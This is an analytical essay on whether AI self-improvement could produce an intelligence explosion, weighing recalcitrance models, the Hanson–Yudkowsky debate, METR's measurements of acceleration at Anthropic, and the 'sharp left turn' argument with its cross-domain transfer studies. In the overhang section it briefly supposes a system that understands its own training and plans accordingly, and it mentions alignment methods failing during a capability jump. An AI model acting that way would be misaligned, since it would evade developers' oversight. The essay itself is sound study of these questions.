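*Recalcitrance* is how little a system improves for a given amount of work. Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the design effort that people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. The measure in bits differs because it leaves out effort. A planner that scores 17.5 bits in every ten-by-ten city contributes no design effort, because it can't change its own code. Engineers can also contribute years of excellent design effort without finding any improvement.

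A high score in bits doesn't imply that a system will improve quickly, even though that score and the effort term in the growth equation are both called "optimisation power". Anyone who argues that the system will improve quickly must also show that its skill extends to AI research and that recalcitrance won't rise fast enough to cancel the extra effort. Putting bits into the equation would also count difficulty twice, because a harder problem already yields fewer bits for the same work, and dividing by recalcitrance would lower the result again.

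With effort in the correct place, the equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is the effort divided by the improvement it produces. Any prediction has to come from assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change. Bostrom argues that people supply most of the effort at first, but that beyond some point the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves.

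Suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its level of intelligence. It starts at level 1 and at first improves by 0.1 a year.

| Recalcitrance | Improvement per year | Level after t years | Time to reach level 2 | Level after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to level | 0.1 | 1 + 0.1t | 10 years | 1.9 |
| Stays constant | 0.1 × level | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years | 2.5 |
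| Falls in inverse proportion to level | 0.1 × level² | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t) | 5 years | 10 |

If recalcitrance rises, growth is linear, because the system can apply more effort each year but also needs more for each step. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If it falls, the system reaches level 100 after 9.9 years and level 1,000 after 9.99, and the formula gives infinite intelligence at 10 years. No real system would reach that, so recalcitrance would have to stop falling before then.

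Early growth is a poor guide to whether a system is growing exponentially or faster. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to only the tenth root of the system's level, the system reaches level 2 after 6.7 years, and the formula diverges after 100 years. After ten years the system is at level 2.87, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth, a difference that few measures of intelligence could detect.

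All these systems optimise themselves, and each supplies more effort as it improves. We therefore can't use the concept of optimisation to predict whether growth will be linear, exponential or explosive, which depends on recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might be low at the critical stage, for example because a new system could immediately use large amounts of existing hardware and text. But a system can make that gain only once, so it could cause a jump in capability but not a lasting fall in recalcitrance.

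### UberTool and the computer mouse

Hanson's main objection was that people have always used tools to improve tools. He imagined a company called UberTool whose tools are especially good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

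Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

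Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A mouse made parts of a programmer's work easier but didn't improve the brain that did the inventing. He argued that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and didn't see why AI systems would build on their earlier successes more than human teams do.

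Engelbart's case shows that a loop can exist without leading to rapid growth, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can itself supply thousands of small insights. Hanson also objected that even if the loop accelerates progress sharply, one project won't necessarily leave the others behind, because ideas leak and competitors copy them. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had less lopsided outcomes than the origin of life, where one form's descendants seem to have eliminated every rival.

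### Eighteen times as many researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs far better evidence than its supporters have offered. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

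This finding can support either side, depending on how one measures progress. Suppose density doubled every two years for 40 years, growing by a factor of about a million over 20 doublings. The effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, but the effort needed to fit one more transistor on a chip fell by a factor of about 58,000. If chips had done the research, and a million times the computing power had been as useful as a million times the researchers, the effort available would have grown much faster than the effort required, and progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

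People designed those chips, though, and it's doubtful that adding computing power is as good as adding researchers. The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more AI agents in parallel mainly helps to get through many problems faster. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, though he acknowledges that the data are thin.

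Evidence from the history of manufacturing is also inconclusive. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* cites a study of industries with exponentially falling costs, in which production doubled faster than costs halved. Costs may therefore have fallen because people put in more and more effort, not because each improvement became easier.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of one. In the model, training a system requires two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half the computation, reducing the improvable one's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. This produces a temporary "growth spurt", unless AI starts to help with the other process too.

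Thorstad also objects that growth will run into physical limits, but these only cap the level a system can reach. In the example with rapidly falling recalcitrance, a cap at level 1,000 would still let the system go from 100 to 1,000 in about a month. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. How much this matters depends on the units, because steady gains in Elo points, as in Hex, can turn near-certain defeat into near-certain victory.

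Thorstad is right that pointing to a feedback loop doesn't establish that there will be an explosion in capability. His objections don't rule one out, though. The loop could be strong enough to cause one despite diminishing returns, bottlenecks and poor teamwork between agents, and we would need measurements to tell whether it is.

### Is the loop strong enough?

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden considered what would happen once AI could do all AI research. They held the supply of computer chips fixed and asked how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If the answer is more than one, fully automated research speeds itself up. They used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which extends well to both sides of that threshold. They also assumed that returns would fall as software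 approached its limits. They concluded that the process would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that there was only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years. These figures are informed guesses about a situation that hasn't yet arisen.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it is now. They use *elasticities*, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In Bostrom's equation, the relevant elasticity is the percentage change in the speed of improvement when the level of capability rises by 1%. It is 0 for linear growth, 1 for exponential growth and 2 for the example that diverges after ten years. Anything above 1 produces what they call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate keeps rising even if the numbers of researchers and chips don't.

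For AI research, they reduce this condition to a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of the effort behind it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled every year, which makes the return 1. For the last number, they use Epoch AI's capability index. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds around 6.5 points. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each extra point makes AI research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents is 9%, so the strength of the loop is

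1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

On this estimate, progress can't yet sustain its own acceleration, but the result is sensitive to its inputs. The same paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing that figure alone would double the return to research and raise the product to about 1.2. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has therefore grown faster than the paper assumes, the return to research is lower than estimated. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

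Even a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress a lot, just as a reactor with k below 1 can still multiply neutrons. If each unit of progress leads to another 0.59 units, which lead to 0.59 × 0.59 more, and so on, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 units. In this model, AI's help would eventually make progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without it. The pace would then stop rising, provided that researchers and chips kept growing at their usual rates and the strength of the loop didn't change.

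Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's data about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They could do tasks of roughly 15 minutes with 80% reliability, and July's results were similar to the average for the year so far. Extrapolating from general benchmarks would have suggested that they could do tasks of about four hours with the same reliability. Naam admits that the benchmarks use different tasks, but he thinks the gap is too wide for that difference alone to explain.

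These data are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about the feedback, because a model that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas look at spending and reach a conclusion similar to Naam's. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work as showing that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where within a few years models went from adding unreliably to solving famous problems.

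*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that improvements can take more and more work and still arrive sooner if more contributors work in parallel or share methods that save others from repeating the same steps. Faster progress therefore doesn't prove that recalcitrance has fallen.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the most direct evidence so far, based on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

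Other figures come from Anthropic. The Decoder reports the company's figures on code and an early staff survey, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes a later poll. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, also contained an estimate.

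| Speed-up | What it refers to | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Average gain in their own productivity that staff reported with the best internal model, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| 8 times | Code produced per developer since before coding agents, spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| 4 times | Median staff estimate of the gain in output from the model Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 Anthropic employees |
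| At least 1.5 times | Pace of progress, Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic |
| 1.7 times | Pace of progress, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic |
| 1.9 times | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The 12-fold and 1.9-fold figures needn't conflict. If AI made 52% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. But the staff figures may also be too high. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and Anthropic said its eightfold figure for code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues based their 9% on reported gains of this kind, so if staff exaggerated, the loop would look stronger than it is.

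METR's estimate of 1.9 is instead based on benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If AI were responsible for 80% of that acceleration, it would multiply the pace by 1.7, which implies a loop strength of about 0.4 in the reactor model. The loop could be stronger if its full effect hasn't yet appeared. Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach the threshold, which implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and an increase in pace of no more than a quarter. METR's result counts against this estimate, because an increase that small fits only the bottom of METR's range. However, a doubled pace would still be expected from a loop below the threshold.

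The result depends heavily on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is urgent, concedes that the results from released models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The Haiku card's figure was lower because METR's data included newer, unreleased models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Cunningham and colleagues had described this possibility in their model, in which systems could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without improving equally fast at most other work.

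METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic evidently expects its competitors to be able to copy what drives its progress, as Hanson predicted in 2008. How long such secrets last will affect whether a strong self-improvement loop speeds up one company or the whole industry.

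## The argument from a general skill of planning

A system might also become much more capable without redesigning itself. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, notes in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that humans can do far more than any other animal, though they have never understood or controlled their own minds well enough to rebuild them. He expects an AI system to make a similar leap eventually, which he calls a "sharp left turn". The system would start to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It wouldn't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans didn't need to be bred for rocket engineering to reach the moon.

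This prediction rests on the claim that choosing actions for their consequences is a single skill, whatever the actions are. A doctor choosing a treatment and a builder choosing a crane both predict what each option would lead to and pick the one with the best result. Yudkowsky calls this skill "consequentialism", in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory. If it is one skill, a system that acquires it should improve in many fields at once.

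### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky defended the idea in September 2021 in online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about safety. In the first, they discussed a system that learns to drive red cars. It can also drive blue cars without being trained on them, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, uses the same example to argue that the methods training finds most easily will also solve problems that people don't want the AI to solve.

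Proving theorems and manipulating people seem to have much less in common than red and blue cars. Yudkowsky thinks they seem so different mainly because few people know what proving a theorem involves. Mathematicians prove small results on the way to large ones, which is planning towards a goal. They also prove theorems with brains that evolved for tasks like chipping stone tools and outwitting other humans.

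He argued that training would find the shared skill instead of a separate trick for each task, because a hard problem contains many subproblems, and a pattern that works on all of them is easier to come across than a separate solution to each. For example, a card that lists which way to turn at each of the 100 junctions with a choice in the ten-by-ten city takes 100 bits, and it is useless in the next city. A program that finds the fastest route on any map might take 1,000 bits. If somebody supplies the maps, the program is shorter than a set of cards once training covers more than ten cities.

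Ngo agreed that people may underestimate such overlaps, but he thought we also tend to lump different abilities together when we don't know how they work, because humans have them all. Yudkowsky accepted this, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being could both see and hear. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written later that month, points out that AI systems had solved several "grand challenges" with far less generality than people had expected them to need.

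In another of their conversations, Ngo asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory had made. Yudkowsky answered that its predictions mostly look like common sense, for instance that people want some things more than others and favour plans likely to get them what they want most. He also said that natural selection and humans are the only two major examples of general optimisation, so a theory can do little more than fit what people already know about them. Ngo's complaint still seems fair, because those predictions would come true whether planning were one skill or people had many separate skills that each evolved for its own reasons.

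The language model GPT-3 had already surprised both Hanson, who had expected AI systems to need separate training in many domains, and Yudkowsky, who said that it generalised more widely than even he had argued it should. Ngo took it as evidence that a system could do a lot of reasoning without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky later granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to that of Paul Christiano, a researcher who expected substantial progress before any explosive phase. Yudkowsky also admitted that in 2008 he had concentrated on self-improvement and missed the more boring route of using much more computing power to build powerful AI.

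### How far, how broadly and how fast

The sharp left turn combines three claims about capability:

- Capabilities generalise far. The system performs well in domains that its training didn't cover, without further tuning.
- They do so simultaneously, so that skills in different domains improve together.
- They do so in a discrete transition, instead of continuously.

The argument requires only that a system's abilities generalise far. They need not reach every field at once or improve suddenly, though either would make the situation more dangerous. A system that mastered physics one year, law five years later and medicine after that would still have generalised far, as would one that improved in every field together over two decades. Soares also claims that the methods for keeping a system aligned with its developers' intentions would fail during the transition, but that is a separate claim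 and needs its own argument.

The example of the red and blue cars mainly supports the claim about distance. In reply to Soares's post, Ngo explained why two abilities that share a structure needn't arrive together. Matter and energy are fundamentally the same, but it takes a vast amount of energy to make a little matter. Before the industrial revolution, someone who knew only that they were the same might have wrongly concluded that people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon create vast amounts of matter. Likewise, even if science and the coherent pursuit of goals share a structure, an AI system could become superhuman at science long before it pursued goals coherently.

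### One missing skill

A *capability overhang* could make progress abrupt. A system has one if it already has many skills but can't make full use of them because it lacks one skill or input. Supplying what it lacks makes all those skills more effective at once.

Suppose a long job requires specialist knowledge, the use of software and the ability to keep track of the work for a week. An AI system has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two and a 5% chance of managing the third. If these chances are independent, it completes about 4% of such jobs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). If its chance of keeping track rises to 90%, it completes about 73%. The gain appears in law, engineering and accounting at the same time, although the system has learned nothing new about any of these fields.

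This explains why the gain could be large and broad, but not why it would be sudden. If the ability to keep track improves by five percentage points a month, it takes 17 months to go from 5% to 90%, and the share of completed jobs rises by about four points a month. An overhang causes a jump only if the missing skill arrives suddenly, or if the other skills are useless until the missing one passes some threshold.

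A missing input is more likely to arrive suddenly than a missing skill, because somebody can add it in one step. Developers could give a model permanent memory, or a user could find a prompt that makes it reason more effectively. A system might also come to understand that it is an AI, how its training works and how people use it, and plan accordingly. That understanding could come quickly if the model already contained the relevant facts.

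Ngo described a system with this kind of gap in 2021. It could run experiments for hours or days and interpret the results brilliantly, but over a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it for long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that systems can overcome such limits without special training. As he recalled, one language model was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo didn't find a tenfold extension surprising. Since then, the time horizons that METR measures have doubled repeatedly over several years. This looks more like a missing skill growing gradually than arriving suddenly, though many other skills also affect those horizons.

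### A planner without a map

Shortest-path algorithms are about as general as a planning skill can be. They work on any real or hypothetical network whose segments have times or costs, whether it represents roads, flights or telephone cables. Yudkowsky made a similar point about an imaginary AI planner that considers only hypothetical situations. He argued that if somebody described the actual situation to it, it would plan for that just as well without being modified.

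But the algorithm can't plan a route without a map and travel times. Suppose a taxi company serves ten cities, each ten blocks by ten, and has accurate maps of eight, but no search program, so its drivers choose routes at random. They average 1.4 bits of optimisation power in every city. When the company installs a search program, the score rises overnight to 17.5 bits in the eight mapped cities but stays at 1.4 in the other two.

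Now suppose the company has the search program from the start but no maps, and surveys one city a month. Its drivers reach 17.5 bits in one more city each month. The company ends up with the same skills and maps, but without the jump. A general planning skill therefore produces sudden, broad improvement only if good models of many domains already exist when it arrives.

Language models may well satisfy that condition, because they learn about many fields from text before developers train them to act. But their knowledge is uneven. A model can be trained on thousands of pages about contract law and still have no information about how a particular office files its contracts.

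Defenders of the argument can answer that building maps is itself a general skill. Yudkowsky attributes human generality partly to the ability to learn new domains. People did not evolve to breathe underwater or fly into space, but they learned enough about both to build the equipment. On this view, the taxi company's two missing maps are a smaller problem, because a capable system could make them.

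Making a map can take a long time, however. A surveyor who wants to time all 220 segments of a city has to cross it at least 20 times, because each crossing uses only one of the 20 segments leading out of the ten junctions just before the halfway point. Knowing how to survey doesn't reveal how long a particular street takes. Arvind Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), makes the same argument about AI. He thinks systems can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so by carrying out real tasks in real organisations, which limits the speed of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who debated the question with him, asked whether better AI might instead transfer what it learns from fields where data is easy to collect.

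In his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) argues that good thinking greatly reduces the need for data. If the surveyor notices that every segment of a street takes the same time, she needs only 22 numbers, one for each street, and can get them from two crossings. A zigzag through the middle covers 20 of the streets, and a trip along the west and north edges covers the other two. Byrnes observes that some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and that the data they need is often already in papers that nobody analysed properly.

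He calls the ability to tell whether an idea makes sense "discernment", and includes it in a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the ones that hold up, and build further ideas on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero improves in a similar way at chess, but the rules of the game determine who won. Law and military strategy have no equivalent test, so an AI system would need discernment of its own to keep improving at them.

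Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models didn't yet have the whole cycle to any significant degree, mainly because they couldn't permanently store what they had worked out. He warned that this judgement might soon be out of date. Models have since solved famous mathematical problems, but mathematics is the easier case for his argument, because software can check a formal proof.

### What human evolution can tell us

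Humans are the main evidence for a sudden gain in general ability. Soares argues that natural selection worked continuously and still produced a species whose abilities departed sharply from earlier trends. With machines, people can fly much faster and higher than other animals and carry much heavier cargo. Yudkowsky sketched how this might have happened without any selection for science. In his account, early humans competed to outwit one another, which favoured brains that could model other people. The same ability let people model themselves, and reflecting on their own thinking made their intelligence more general.

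Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributes the sudden growth in human capability to a one-time change. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but almost all of it is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Once humans began to pass on what they learned through language and culture, knowledge could accumulate far faster than genes could change. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to fix, because their models already learn from humanity's accumulated writing. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect AI systems to repeat the human leap.

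*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development doesn't make it irrelevant to every other, since that standard would rule out most arguments from historical comparison. The objection is reasonable, but it shows only that evolution can still count as evidence. If Pope's explanation of the leap is right, the comparison with evolution is still much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

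Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope considers only how people pass on ideas and neglects how they choose between ideas and build on the good ones, which they are still doing. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome with a program's code, and a person's lifetime of learning with a training run. In place of evolution, he imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs human brains 100,000 years ago, leaves people alone and returns in 2025. She finds them playing video games, taking drugs to curb the appetite she gave them, and living in ways she could never have predicted. He expects that she would be even more surprised if she left for another 100,000 years and came back.

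The story supports wide generalisation better than it supports a sudden transition. As Byrnes tells it, Ev's first humans had roughly the same intelligence as people today, but their descendants took almost all of the 100,000 years to build a rocket. They needed to accumulate knowledge first, much as the taxi company needed maps. An AI system could start with human knowledge and might add to it much faster, so the delay could be far shorter, but the human example doesn't show how short. Byrnes thinks a new training method might produce the change in a single run, though he would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years.

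### Does practice in one field help in others?

Researchers can test part of the argument directly by training a language model in one domain and testing it in another. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026 with reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers. *REASONING GYM* (2025) kept all problems from the test domain out of the training and ran each experiment three times. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports results for models trained only on mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares six domains, and *When Domains Interact* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on four domains separately.

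| Study | Practice | What improved elsewhere | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REASONING GYM* | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra (+29.1%) and geometry (+22.3%) | |
| *REASONING GYM* | Games | Algebra (+21.8%) and cognition tasks (+13.1%) | |
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | Mathematics | Puzzles, from 9% to between 21% and 24% | Coding got worse |
| *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* | Other domains | Mathematics, coding and science | Logic, simulation and tables gained little |
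| *When Domains Interact* | Any of four domains | Mathematics, by about 20 points, and science to a lesser extent | Logic and puzzles hardly changed |

In the last study, the model's score in mathematics rose by about 20 points whichever domain it practised, so much of the gain can't have come from learning more mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* suggests that models already know a lot about mathematics, coding and science from their original training, and that practice in other fields helps them use that knowledge. They know less about fields such as logic and simulation, where they improve mainly by practising those fields directly. This looks like a small capability overhang. It also fits the taxi company example, because practice elsewhere helped most where the models already had good maps, meaning knowledge from their original training.

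However, the practice may have taught the models only to write out their working or present answers in the expected form, rather than to plan. Practice in other fields helped considerably less on harder tests of mathematics and coding. Results also varied between studies. Practice in mathematics improved performance on puzzles in one study but hardly affected it in another. Coding improved after practice in other fields in one study but got worse after practice in mathematics in another. A single general skill should have produced a more regular pattern.

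The way a model learns also affects how well its skills transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that, of more than 20 reasoning models that were good at mathematics, only some had also improved in other fields. Models that had learned by reinforcement, where only the result counts, generalised much better than models that had learned to imitate worked examples, and the latter often lost skills outside mathematics. This is what one would expect on Yudkowsky's view, since reinforcement rewards a model for the consequences of what it does. But according to *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models that learned mathematics by reinforcement gained only a little in other fields, and their advantage was partly that they lost less.

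All these experiments tested reasoning, and evidence about agents is scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes agents that practise only on mathematics problems, using a tool that runs code. To help the agents apply what they learned in other fields, the researchers gave them a standard format for tools and prompts. A route planner also needs a standard format, because it can search a network only after somebody has described it as junctions and the distances between them.

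Small models may also be a poor guide to the largest ones, which companies train on many fields at once. Progress looks uneven even in the largest models. The recent acceleration at Anthropic may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and the research tasks that OpenAI's models can do reliably are much shorter than general benchmarks would suggest. Both findings count against the claim that capabilities improve simultaneously, but they are compatible with capabilities that generalise far and reach some fields later than others.
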